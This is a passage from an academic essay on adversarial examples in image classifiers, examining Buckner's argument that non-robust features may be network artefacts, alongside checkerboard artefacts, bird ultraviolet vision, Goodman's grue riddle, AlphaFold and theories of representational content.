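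The checkerboard pattern is most visible in strong colours, however. A layer can produce the average colour by adding the same constant everywhere, so the uneven part of the calculation contributes little. Bright red is far from the average and needs a large contribution from the uneven part, which makes the pattern visible. Checkerboards therefore depend on the picture as well as the method, as Buckner's definition of an artefact requires.

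### From generators to classifiers

Step 3 has to hold for networks that turn a picture into scores, such as GoogLeNet in the panda example. A checkerboard in a generator's output may seem irrelevant to these networks because they don't generate pictures.

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which run the calculation in the opposite direction. The kernel moves across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each stop. If it is three pixels wide and moves in steps of two, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. With all the weights at 1, a bright dot adds 2 to the layer's total output in one position and 1 if it moves a single pixel sideways. This difference comes entirely from how the layer samples the picture. Wider kernels reduce the imbalance. With the same step size, a kernel seven pixels wide counts each pixel three or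 four times. Training can also compensate, under the same condition on the weights as before.

The imbalance matters more in gradients. Computing how each pixel affects a convolutional layer requires a deconvolution, so the gradient can contain a checkerboard even when the network doesn't generate images. Odena and colleagues saw the effects in generators trained against a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs and whose gradient guides the generator. The generated pictures had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer moved in steps of two, but a very mild one when it moved in steps of one.

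An attacker also uses a classifier's gradient to change a picture. Suppose a three-by-three kernel with equal weights moves in steps of two pixels, and every output of the layer counts equally towards a score. The gradient is then smallest at a quarter of the pixels, twice as large at half of them, and four times as large at the remaining quarter. If the perturbation's overall length is limited, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so the checkerboard appears in the perturbation, and the quarter of the pixels with the largest gradient produces 64% of the change in the score. If the change to each pixel is capped instead, all the pixels change by the same amount, and that quarter still produces 44%.

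Odena and colleagues suggested that such imbalances might make adversarial examples worse, but they did not investigate this. Some further evidence that classifiers' gradients leave grids in pictures comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, for style transfer. This technique adjusts the pixels of one picture until the classifier's early layers respond to it as they do to a picture in another style. The transfer worked, but the resulting pictures contained checkerboard patterns.

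So step 3 holds for classifiers as well. But step 4 needs an added pattern that also helps to predict labels, and the grid is a poor candidate. It is the same whether the attacker aims at "cat" or "dog", so a second network can't learn the difference from the grid alone. At most, the grid varies the strength of some other, class-specific pattern from pixel to pixel.

Buckner suggests another candidate, Goh's mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. We could always replace such a mixture with its useful part, so there seems little reason to keep it. Trained networks may well contain such mixtures, but, as Engstrom and colleagues pointed out, they can't explain the fixed-target result. The argument therefore still lacks a worked example of a classifier's feature that is predictive, non-robust and an artefact of the network.

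### Three places a pattern can come from

A natural objection is that the pattern must be in the images, because the second network in the fixed-target experiment was trained only on pictures and labels and then succeeded on unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as derived from patterns in the data distribution, and refer to the "inherent geometry of the data".

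Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the second network reconstructed the first one, including its artefacts, from its predictions. A few labelled points are enough to determine a linear classifier, but deep networks are so flexible that many different ones can produce the same predictions. They cite researchers who failed to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its predictions on random noise, and their own experiments used a 50-layer network.

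Something in the photographs must therefore help the second network, just as real flickering light in the forest triggered the cyclist's aura. A second cyclist with the same kind of migraine would have had an aura in the same place, but the two cyclists' agreement would show only that the forest contained a trigger, not a jagged arc. Likewise, two networks built from similar layers may respond to the same trigger in a photograph with the same processed pattern.

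A feature is a function of the image, and its correlation with the label is a fact about the images, but neither fact rules out that the feature is an artefact. For a given lens and camera position, a lens flare is also a function of the scene, and its correlation with the lamps is a fact about scenes, yet the flare is not in the room. It is more useful to ask why the feature takes the form it does and why it correlates with the label, and there are three places to look for answers.

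One possible source of non-robust features is the world itself. For example, the fine texture of fur could be a reliable sign of a cat and still be easy to disturb. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a similar idea, that non-robust features respond not only to statistical artefacts in a dataset but also to small patterns that are usually entangled with the larger ones people recognise. If so, a perturbation aimed at the larger patterns should also disturb the small ones. The paper reports that robust classifiers, which rely more on larger patterns, are better than ordinary ones for making adversarial examples that transfer to other classifiers. This supports the idea of entanglement but doesn't establish its cause, which might be how fur grows, how cameras record it or how networks learn.

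Artefacts can also come from the making of the dataset. Before a photograph reaches a network, a camera has recorded it, software has compressed and resized it, and a person has chosen and labelled it. Suppose a zebra's stripes repeat every three pixels and a program halves the picture by keeping every second pixel. The pixels it keeps fall on the first, third and second places in the stripe pattern, and then on the first again. The stripes in the smaller picture still repeat every three pixels, when they should repeat every one and a half, so they look twice as wide as they should. Better programs blur the picture first to prevent this. A network could use the wide stripes, which no zebra has, to label any zebra picture that had passed through the same program.

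Particle physics has a similar problem. Boge's (2024) *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* describes how physicists train networks on simulated collisions to recognise particles that nobody has yet observed. The physicists have to assume a mass for the simulated particle. A network can come to depend on that value and miss a real particle with a different mass. Boge adds that subtler artefacts of a simulation could match the patterns a network uses without corresponding to anything meaningful.

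The remaining place is the network, with its kernels, step sizes and training method. An operation is assigned to the network by where it happens, not by its type. For example, keeping every second pixel affects the stripes in the same way whether a resizing program does it before training or a layer does it inside the classifier.

The relabelling experiments can't distinguish between the first two places. Their test photographs were new but had been prepared in the same way as the training photographs, so a trace of that preparation would have been just as useful on the test, even though it was in the data and not in the animals. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, but that result doesn't help much because its makers drew on the same large collection of tiny pictures as CIFAR-10 and followed a similar procedure.

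### When only the data change

Engstrom and colleagues stress that networks with the same design and training method became more robust when they learned from images that a robust network had filtered. If the non-robust features came from the network's processing, we might expect them to reappear whatever images the network learned from.

But an artefact comes from an interaction, so changing either side can remove it. If we turn off the lamps and photograph the room again with the same lens, the flare disappears, even though the lens helped cause it. The filtered pictures may likewise have lacked whatever sets off the fragile features in an ordinary network.

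The result rules out one version of Buckner's claim, that every adversarial weakness comes from a network's design alone, as the checkerboards of untrained generators do. If that were so, filtering the training pictures would have made no difference, but it made networks much more robust. They were still less robust than adversarially trained networks, and overfitting, imperfect filtering or the networks' design may account for the gap.

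Engstrom and colleagues allow that some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain network designs, which puts them closer to Buckner than the slogan "features, not bugs" suggests. Such a feature would depend on both the data and the network, but it wouldn't have to be an artefact. A particular design might be needed to detect a real pattern, just as a microscope is needed to see a cell.

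A different worry is that the reply about interactions makes it hard to see what result could count against the claim that a feature is an artefact. The reply allows an artefact to disappear when either the data or the network changes, but every network's output depends on both. Step 4 is almost impossible to refute, as claims that something may exist usually are.

Claims about particular patterns are easier to test, as the work on checkerboards shows. Odena and colleagues identified the step that caused the pattern, and the pattern disappeared when they replaced that step. They also linked the spacing of the pattern to the number of layers that used the step. To make a comparable claim about a non-robust feature, researchers would have to identify the operation that produces it and the property of the photographs that triggers it. They should also predict how the feature will change when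 an engineer alters that operation and keeps the photographs the same. Showing that the feature disappears wouldn't be enough, because a network with a worse design might also stop detecting real patterns.

*From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Buckner, 2023) takes up the much older dispute about how much of our knowledge comes from experience. It suggests building some systems with abstract knowledge programmed in and others that must learn it, then comparing how well they do. Artefacts seem better suited to this approach than innate knowledge is, because engineers can swap a single layer and leave everything else unchanged.

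### Buckner's three cuts

Buckner proposes to sort the features that networks learn by making three cuts, one after another.

1. Is the feature predictive? Researchers already test this by trying a network on data that it has not seen.
2. If it is predictive, can people recognise it, or is it human-inscrutable?
3. If it is inscrutable, is it an artefact, or is it a pattern inherent in the data that only non-human processing can detect?

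Researchers would then treat artefacts with more suspicion until they understood where the artefacts came from and how to deal with them. The scheme is useful because it separates questions that the debate had conflated. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments concern the first distinction, and Zhou and Firestone's, in which people guessed a machine's labels, bear on the second. Neither set was designed to draw the third.

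The second distinction needs some correction. Buckner equates robust features with those people can recognise and non-robust features with those they can't, and Ilyas and colleagues encourage this by calling non-robust features brittle and "thus" incomprehensible to humans. But robustness depends on how a feature responds to a permitted perturbation, not on whether people can understand it. In the earlier example of 10,000 faint pixels, the non-robust feature was their sum. People couldn't see such a small difference in brightness, but anyone can understand what the feature is. Robust classifiers also still disagree with people about many pictures, so a feature can presumably be robust and still be unfamiliar to us.

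The third distinction is also too narrow, because it applies only to inscrutable features. If most of the horse pictures in a collection carried the same photographer's watermark, the watermark would be predictive, robust and plainly visible, but it would not be part of a horse. We would want to ask where it came from even though it is not inscrutable.

The watermark and the zebra's doubled stripes are also hard to place in Buckner's scheme. Both are inherent in the data, since they are in the image files before any network processes them, but a zoologist would call them artefacts. The third cut should therefore have three outcomes, for patterns that come from the world, from the making of the dataset and from the network. Many features will probably come from more than one of these sources, and the question will then be how much each contributes.

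### The cost of discarding and the risk of trusting

Checkerboards illustrate step 5. Once researchers knew the cause, they could remove the pattern by changing the enlarging step. They could also use the pattern to identify generated pictures, and Buckner notes that it may carry information about where the edges of objects typically are.

Knowing a pattern's origin is not strictly necessary to use it or always enough to correct for it, though. Buckner could have used the aura as a sign of the forest without knowing anything about the visual cortex, but would not have known that the sign would fail on a cloudy day. The brain-imaging researchers knew that head movement had distorted their scans, yet their corrections created a new problem with breathing. A theory of origin mainly helps us predict when a pattern will stop being reliable and what else we may disturb by removing it.

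Buckner points out that networks trained on pictures filtered to remove non-robust features lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most of this loss had another cause, since networks trained on control pictures, filtered through an ordinary network, also lost nearly 8 points. We can therefore attribute about 2 points to the missing features. Adversarial training on the original photographs lowered accuracy by about 4 points. These losses are moderate for a task that people do well anyway, but they could be much larger in a science where people have no good features of their own to use instead.

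The risk of relying on an artefact depends on the use. A program that sorts holiday photographs can exploit a trace left by the camera as long as people use similar cameras. A physicist who relies on a trace left by the simulation may miss the particle the experiment was meant to find.

Buckner has weighed the two sides differently in different works. *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour* (Buckner, 2021) criticises people who compare machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability. It also suggests that networks' classifications of adversarial examples may be correct, and that people may fail to use the features behind them because our perception or thinking is less acute. That goes further than the evidence, because a feature that reliably indicates gibbons in ordinary photographs can be misleading when an attacker has added it to a photograph of a panda. The abstract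 of a talk from the same year, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires A Theory Of Artifacts For Deep Learning* (Buckner, 2021), returns to the more cautious position of leaving open whether the features are reliable objects of study or processing artefacts.

In the most direct published response to the argument, Boge accepts the distinction between artefacts and inherent patterns but disagrees about its implications. One disagreement is over whether a network might have concepts alien to ours. Boge compares a network fooled by a tiny perturbation to a police officer who lets a wanted man through a checkpoint because he has put on a little make-up. We would hardly explain the officer's mistake by supposing that he has alien concepts. Boge prefers a simpler account, in which training links a network's internal responses to certain pixel patterns and the perturbation breaks that link.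 This account is compatible with all three sources of the patterns because it doesn't specify where they come from.

Boge's other complaint is that Buckner treats inscrutable features more as an opportunity than as a problem. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues, and researchers use its name for networks that succeed by relying on something irrelevant. Boge worries about the reverse case, an "Actually Smart Hans", in which the network has found features that hold across the data and predict very well, but that no scientist has a concept for. We would then have better predictions without understanding why they worked. A complete theory of artefacts would not solve this problem, because the problem arises only for features that have survived the third cut.

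## Real patterns that people cannot detect

A feature that remains after Buckner's third cut is a real pattern, a regularity in the thing studied that does not depend on how it is detected. If non-robust features are real patterns, an attacker who makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon does so by adding a faint version of something that photographs of real gibbons contain but people cannot detect.

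### Colours that only birds can see

Buckner illustrates this possibility with bird vision. Most people have three types of colour receptor in their eyes. *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* explains that birds have a fourth, sensitive to ultraviolet light, which adds another dimension to the colours they can distinguish. Each type of receptor in effect computes a weighted sum of the light at different wavelengths. If two feathers differ only at wavelengths to which all three of our receptors give zero weight, we get the same three numbers from both, so we can't tell them apart however carefully we look. A bird also gets a fourth number, which differs between the two feathers.

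Male and female Himalayan black bulbuls, a species of songbird, look the same to people but reflect ultraviolet light differently. Hung, Yeung and colleagues (2017) found this difference in *Himalayan black bulbuls (Hypsipetes leucocephalus niggerimus) exhibit sexual dichromatism under ultraviolet light* by using a spectrometer to measure the light reflected from ten parts of each bird's body.

Such differences seem to be common. *Light matters* cites a study by Eaton of 139 species of perching birds whose sexes look alike to people. In a model of how birds tell colours apart, the sexes differed detectably in 92.8% of these species. Many of the differences may be slight, though. In the paper's own sample of 33 Amazonian species, about 82% had at least one patch of plumage that differed detectably between the sexes, but only about 27% did when the threshold for detection was doubled. These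 figures come from a model, but experiments have shown that hummingbirds can distinguish colours containing ultraviolet.

Buckner calls the additional colours real features of the plumage. The light that a feather reflects does not depend on the viewer's visual system, even though the experience of colour does. The case is convincing because a spectrometer, which works differently from a bird's eye, registers the same difference, and because we know why our eyes miss it. We do not yet have comparable evidence for a typical non-robust feature.

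The comparison with networks is also imperfect, because an image classifier has no extra receptor. It receives the same pixel values that a screen shows to a person. If people miss a pattern in them, either it must be too faint for our eyes or we must be unable to combine thousands of small differences. Buckner observes that we can only guess what a bird's colour experience is like, but a biologist can still understand which feathers reflect ultraviolet and why this might matter to a mate.

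### Unseen, reversible and incomprehensible

People who debate non-robust features often conflate three properties. A perturbation is imperceptible if people looking at the picture don't notice it. A feature is non-robust if a permitted perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. A feature is human-inscrutable if people can't recognise or understand it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* calls non-robust features themselves imperceptible and meaningless to humans. Buckner writes that "non-robust" simply means "incomprehensible to humans" in the language of machine learning. But some simple cases show that a feature can be non-robust, imperceptible or incomprehensible to humans without being all three.

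- **Faint pixels.** This is the earlier example, in which the useful feature is the sum of 10,000 pixels.
- **A telltale pixel.** Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe a version of the MNIST digits in which the position of a single pixel gives away the label. An attacker who may change two pixels can turn off the telltale pixel and light another.
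- **An arbitrary list.** Suppose a picture consists of 16 squares, each clearly black or clearly white. There are 65,536 such pictures, and someone has put a random half of them in one class. A large enough network could memorise the list, but people would never learn to recognise the class.

| Feature | Would people notice the change that reverses it? | Is it non-robust? | Can people grasp it? |
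|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 10,000 faint pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position of one telltale pixel | Yes, if they look closely | Yes, if the attacker may change two pixels | Yes |
| Membership of an arbitrary list | Yes, because a whole square has to change colour | No | No |

So a feature's robustness doesn't determine whether people can understand it. The robustness of the telltale pixel also depends on the attacker's limit. The feature would be robust if the attacker could change every pixel value, but only by up to 8/255.

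Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless infer that brittle features are incomprehensible to people, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* similarly presents incomprehensibility as a side effect of brittleness. The reasoning is presumably that an attacker may make only changes that people don't notice, so if such a change reverses a feature, people can't be seeing that feature in the picture.

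If the limit on perturbations really does keep changes unnoticeable, it follows that people don't recognise non-robust features by looking. They might still be able to understand these features with the right instrument, as a doctor can't see a patient's blood sugar but understands what it is and can measure it. The formal definitions leave this question open because they don't refer to people.

A perturbation's appearance can also mislead us, because the change that alters a feature need not resemble what the feature responds to. For example, a network might respond to plainly visible whiskers, but be so sensitive to small changes in the pixels that a faint speckle switches the response off. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* similarly argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and may therefore be easier to interpret than they appear.

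Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found a way to make some perturbations recognisable to people. They suspected that each network's perturbation contains part of a recognisable shape, obscured by noise that differs from network to network. To test this, they took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and computed perturbations for each photograph on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph and rescaled the result to make it visible. The averages showed shapes such as the outline of a shark. People shown only an averaged perturbation correctly named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

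The recognisable part also caused much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Perturbing only the pixels inside the object's outline cut this to 32–37%, depending on the attack, while perturbing only the background cut it to 61–69%.

These attacks pushed each picture away from its own class without aiming at another. The perturbation contained the object's own features with light and dark reversed, so it partly cancelled them. This suggests that networks are fragile partly because they respond to shapes that people use too. But averaging perturbations across networks may exaggerate how readable they are, because it keeps what the networks have in common and cancels what is peculiar to each. A separate classifier identified the class from a single network's perturbations about 5% of the time, which is chance level.

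### Fine detail that looks blank

An experiment with no attacker gives better evidence for useful patterns that people can't see. We can describe a picture as a sum of waves, where low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas and high frequencies are fine variations from one pixel to the next. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies, and a low-pass filter removes the high ones.

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52 and so on. A high-pass filter removes the average of 0.51 and leaves −0.01, +0.01, −0.01, +0.01. If we add these numbers to mid-grey and display the result, the row looks blank. Dividing them by their standard deviation of 0.01 first gives −1, +1, −1, +1, which appear as bold stripes.

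Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on severely filtered photographs and tested them on photographs filtered in the same way. With 1,000 classes, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Networks given only high frequencies were right more than 50% of the time, although the pictures were nearly invisible to people until the researchers rescaled them as in the example. Networks given only low frequencies were right more than 30% of the time, from pictures that looked to people like simple blobs of colour they could not identify.

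Hendrycks and Gilmer raised the high-frequency result in the *Distill* exchange to argue for studying kinds of robustness beyond resistance to small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it as another sign that networks will use any helpful feature, even those that seem incomprehensible to people.

This experiment avoids a weakness of the relabelling experiments, in which a trained network produced every perturbation and could have introduced the useful patterns itself. A fixed mathematical filter produced these pictures, so the useful patterns must have been in the photographs. As in the relabelling experiments, though, they might come from cameras or image compression rather than from the animals. Rescaling also makes the patterns visible, so people may be able to understand them.

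The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary networks use high frequencies, since these networks had been trained to do without the rest of the picture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) provides some evidence that they do. When a severe filter removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinarily trained network labelled only 18.6% correctly, while a network trained to depend on low frequencies labelled 78.3% correctly. The blurred pictures therefore still contained most of the necessary information, but the ordinary network had learned to rely on something else.

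Yin and colleagues thought these high-frequency features were probably related to the ones Ilyas and colleagues found. As evidence, they found that perturbations made for ordinary networks are concentrated more in the high frequencies, and that adversarial training shifts them towards the low ones. This shift also makes networks more vulnerable to changes in low frequencies. Severely altering a photograph's contrast mostly affects those frequencies, and adversarial training reduced accuracy on such photographs from 85.66% to 55.29%. A network that resists an attacker's small changes is therefore not necessarily reliable under other conditions.

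### Green, grue and evolved similarity

Even if a hidden pattern is really in the photographs, it may not be a sensible basis for predictions. Buckner approaches this question through Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, which have so far all been both green and "grue" (green before some future date or blue after it).

David Hume argued that past regularities don't by themselves justify predictions about the future. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) distinguishes this problem from Goodman's "new riddle", which is why we regard "emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture but not "emeralds are grue", when the data support both equally. Goodman called terms like "green" projectible, meaning that we may extend them from observed cases to new ones, but this label doesn't explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" isn't.

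An obvious reply is that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second invented word, "bleen", for anything that is blue before the date or green after it.

| Colour in ordinary words | Before the date | After the date |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue | Bleen | Grue |

For people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word with a date in its definition, "grue before the date and bleen afterwards".

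Appeals to simplicity have the same problem. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes how the mathematical theory of machine learning relies on Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports Goodman's reply that what counts as simple depends on our language. It similarly differs between networks and people. A network can easily compute a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, which is hopeless for a person, but a description that people find simple, such as "has pointed ears", is very complicated to express in pixel values.

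Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning we have long used it to classify things and justify predictions. Buckner finds this pessimistic, because our habits might be a historical accident.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, suggested that people have an innate sense of which things are similar, which natural selection presumably shaped. Ancestors who noticed what green things have in common made better predictions about their surroundings, and more of them survived. This explains why "green" seems natural to us and gives us some reason to trust it. But it can't fully solve Goodman's riddle, because all the selection so far happened before the date in the definition of "grue", when a creature that grouped things by grueness would have done just as well.

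Buckner is more interested in whether we should trust properties that don't seem natural to us, such as non-robust features, which Quine's answer leaves open. Evolution gives us no special reason to trust them, but that is no reason to reject them. Quine thought that mature sciences would gradually replace our innate sense of similarity with whatever classifications worked best in their theories. Buckner therefore asks whether networks offer another starting point for science, free of the limits of human perception.

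This seems right for subjects that our ancestors never had to deal with. Natural selection could hardly have given us a feeling for how proteins fold, so our failure to make sense of a feature of proteins is very weak evidence that the feature isn't real. The argument is weaker for photographs of cats and dogs, since people evolved to recognise animals and already do it well.

Comparing non-robust features to grue is less convincing. "Grue" also passes every test on new emeralds before the date, but only because Goodman defined it to agree with "green" in all those cases. Non-robust features could have failed on new photographs. In the fixed-target experiment they succeeded, even though the visible content of the training pictures pointed to the wrong labels, so their success could not have come from that content.

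Goh's mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one is the closest match to grue, because all its success comes from the useful feature. Buckner also compares the mixture to grue.

The comparison with "grue" works better as a warning about tests. Researchers usually draw their test photographs from the same source as the training photographs, just as all our emeralds come from before the date in the definition of "grue". Success on such a test can't show whether an image feature will keep working when conditions change, which might happen because of a new camera or an attacker. To judge that, we need some idea of why the feature has worked so far.

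### The example of protein folding

Buckner's main example of a science that might depend on inscrutable features is the study of protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. By one estimate, an unfolded chain has about 10¹⁴³ possible arrangements, and many philosophers doubted that anyone could explain the final shape from the chemistry of its amino acids. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's deep-learning system, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in an international prediction contest.

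Buckner speculates that such networks may succeed by finding "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread across the whole chain. We might compare these fingerprints to the non-robust features in photographs, since both are complex, predictive and hard for people to understand. Buckner says that whether biologists should rely on the fingerprints depends on whether they are artefacts.

More is now known about what these systems use. Boge reports that AlphaFold2, the next version, matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements for about two thirds of the test proteins in the 2020 contest. It combines the evolutionary history of proteins with known physical forces and geometric constraints. The evolutionary information includes covariation, the tendency of some positions in the chain to change together across related proteins. For instance, if two amino acids touch in the folded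 protein, a change in one may survive only when the other changes to fit.

Biologists understood these signals before AlphaFold2 existed, and its designers built them in. Its success is therefore less alien than Buckner speculated, although this doesn't explain how the trained network combines the signals. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly improving our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

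It is also unclear what would make a protein feature non-robust. We assume that a tiny change to a photograph leaves the correct label the same because people see no difference. But replacing one amino acid can change a protein's shape, in which case the network's prediction should change too. A feature can also be complex and spread across the whole input without being easy to reverse. Proteins are a better test case than photographs in one way, because laboratory measurements can show whether a prediction is correct without relying on what looks similar to people.

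### Accurate predictions without the concepts

In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem, a network predicts well from features that no scientist has a concept for. Those features could be robust or non-robust. Scientists would also lack the concepts to build a theory of their own.

Boge discusses SciNet, a network that learned the right physical quantities without being given them. Researchers trained it to predict a simulated pendulum's future position from its past positions, and made it compress the information into three internal numbers. Two of these came to match the physical constants for the pendulum's damping and restoring force, and the network barely used the third. But the researchers could recognise the constants only because they already knew which ones to compare the numbers with. In a field without the right concepts, they would have had useful numbers but no idea what those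 numbers measured.

Boge also describes a study that worked in the opposite direction. Physicists trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produce a new particle, then removed the information about the particle's mass from the data. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which other particles scattered. Scientists could use this method to look for an Actually Smart Hans. If a network still did better than chance after they had removed every quantity they could think of, it would be using something for which they had no concept, though this might be an artefact.

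Boge thinks methods for interpreting networks will help only partly, and less so when a subject needs many new concepts at once. He argues that networks have only functional stand-ins for concepts, which would make it harder for us to get explanations of their findings from them. Buckner similarly thinks that features people can never grasp are unlikely to give us the sense of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to explanation. But he also thinks followers of Quine should accept such features if they improve prediction and control.

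Science has relied on unexplained patterns before. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the wavelengths of light that atoms give off. For hydrogen it is:

wavelength = 1 / [*R* · (1/*n*² − 1/*m*²)]

Here *R* is a constant of about 0.01097 per nanometre, and *n* and *m* are whole numbers. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Rydberg did not know why it worked. Niels Bohr explained it with concepts unknown to Rydberg, and later said that the formula had strongly influenced his model of the atom.

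So it can be reasonable to use a pattern before anyone understands it, and the pattern may lead to the missing concepts. But Rydberg's formula was unusually helpful because it was short and its whole numbers needed explaining. A feature that depends on millions of weights gives a theorist much less to work with.

When scientists don't understand the patterns a network uses, they have to rely on tests, which cover only the conditions they thought to include. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* shows how much this can matter in medicine. The researchers compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images altered by blurring, noise, contrast changes and similar effects. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

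| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, altered | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, altered | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The researchers also trained networks on perturbed images with random target labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. These networks reached 59% accuracy on clean tissue slides, where chance was 11%, and 82% on clean chest X-rays, where chance was 50%. Some of this accuracy may have come from robust features, as Goh found for the random-target experiment on CIFAR-10. On altered images, the networks did only slightly better than chance for every image type except chest X-rays.

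Features that disappear when an image is blurred may still be real. Hung and colleagues point out that the colours of bird specimens fade in museums, which does not mean that the living birds had no colour. But a hospital that relied on such features would need to know when they disappear. If its doctors knew that a network was using fine texture in the tissue, they could predict that a slightly unfocused microscope would ruin its diagnoses. Knowing only that it was 89% accurate on clean slides, they might not discover the problem until patients had been misdiagnosed.

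## Representational content or by-product of training

Doctors who explain that a network diagnoses slides from fine texture in the tissue are claiming both that the pattern comes from the tissue and that the network uses it because it helps with the diagnosis. Either claim can be true without the other, since a network may detect a pattern in the tissue without using it, or use a helpful pattern that its own layers produced.

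A by-product is a pattern that training produces in a network, but not because the pattern helps the network succeed. The table separates whether the network uses a pattern from how the pattern arose.

| Where the pattern comes from | The network uses it because it helps | It is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The total of 10,000 faint pixels, which predicts the label | A trace of the photograph's overall brightness that survives in a hidden layer, although the final sum gives it no weight |
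| The network's processing | Falsely widened zebra stripes, if a layer that skips pixels creates them and later layers use them to recognise zebras | The checkerboard that deconvolution leaves in generated pictures |

Only the checkerboard case has been documented in real networks; the other three are illustrations. Buckner's argument lacks a worked example, and a real counterpart of the zebra case would partly supply one.

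The widened stripes are an artefact by Buckner's definition. But if they appear whenever a picture contains a zebra, a later layer that raises the "zebra" score in response is using a reliable sign. An artefact can therefore have content, or be about something, once later layers come to rely on it. Whether the wide stripes are about zebras depends on what gives an internal state its content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) says that a theory of content should explain both why a state is about anything at all and why it is about one thing rather than another. The theory should also allow for error, since a state that could never be wrong would hardly count as representing anything. Philosophers developed these theories for minds, and *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* concludes that none of the main ones gives plausible contents to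 all mental states. The theories are still useful here because each identifies something we could look for in a network.

### Content from correlation

On the simplest view, a state represents whatever causes it or reliably occurs with it. A state in GoogLeNet's last hidden layer that is active for photographs of gibbons and raises the "gibbon" score would therefore represent gibbons.

The altered panda activates the same state as a gibbon does. If the state represents whatever activates it, it must represent "a gibbon or a suitably altered panda", and the network has made no error in applying it to the altered panda. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It arises for any theory that explains representation by causes alone, because each apparent mistake adds another item to the list of things the state represents.

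The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a state can misrepresent something by distinguishing what the state indicates from what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle doesn't indicate the fuel level, but it still has that function, so it can be wrong. In Dretske's strict version, a state indicates something only if that thing is certain, given the state. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that this version makes error too rare, while a looser one leaves too many candidates for what the state represents.

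The faint pixels illustrate both problems. Their total has the right sign 84% of the time, so a positive total doesn't strictly indicate class +1. It does strictly indicate that the pixels add up to more than zero, but this is still true under attack. If that is all the state represents, an attacker could never make it wrong. If we accept 84% as good enough, the total indicates the class, but it also indicates anything else that occurs with the class about as often.

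Some of these correlates will be accidental. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations between a model's internal activity and a property of interest become more numerous as models grow. Suppose, for example, that a network's units respond at random to 1,000 photographs, half of which show gibbons. One unit's activity would typically correlate with "gibbon" at about 0.03 in either direction. The highest correlation among 100 units would be about 0.08, and among a million units about 0.15.

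Testing these correlations on new photographs would show that they arose by chance. The trace of brightness in the table would pass this test if photographs of gibbons tend to be darker than others, because it would still correlate with the label even though the network does nothing with it.

### What training selects for

Theories based on selection exclude such idle correlates on the basis of why a state exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is its function. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories of this kind, which derive a state's content from functions in this sense.

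*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) explains the underlying distinction with a toy described by the philosopher Sober. The toy is a cylinder divided into three levels by two layers with holes, which are smaller in the lower layer. Someone puts in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, and shakes. The balls that reach the bottom are all small and all red, so there has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because size determined which balls got through. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not.

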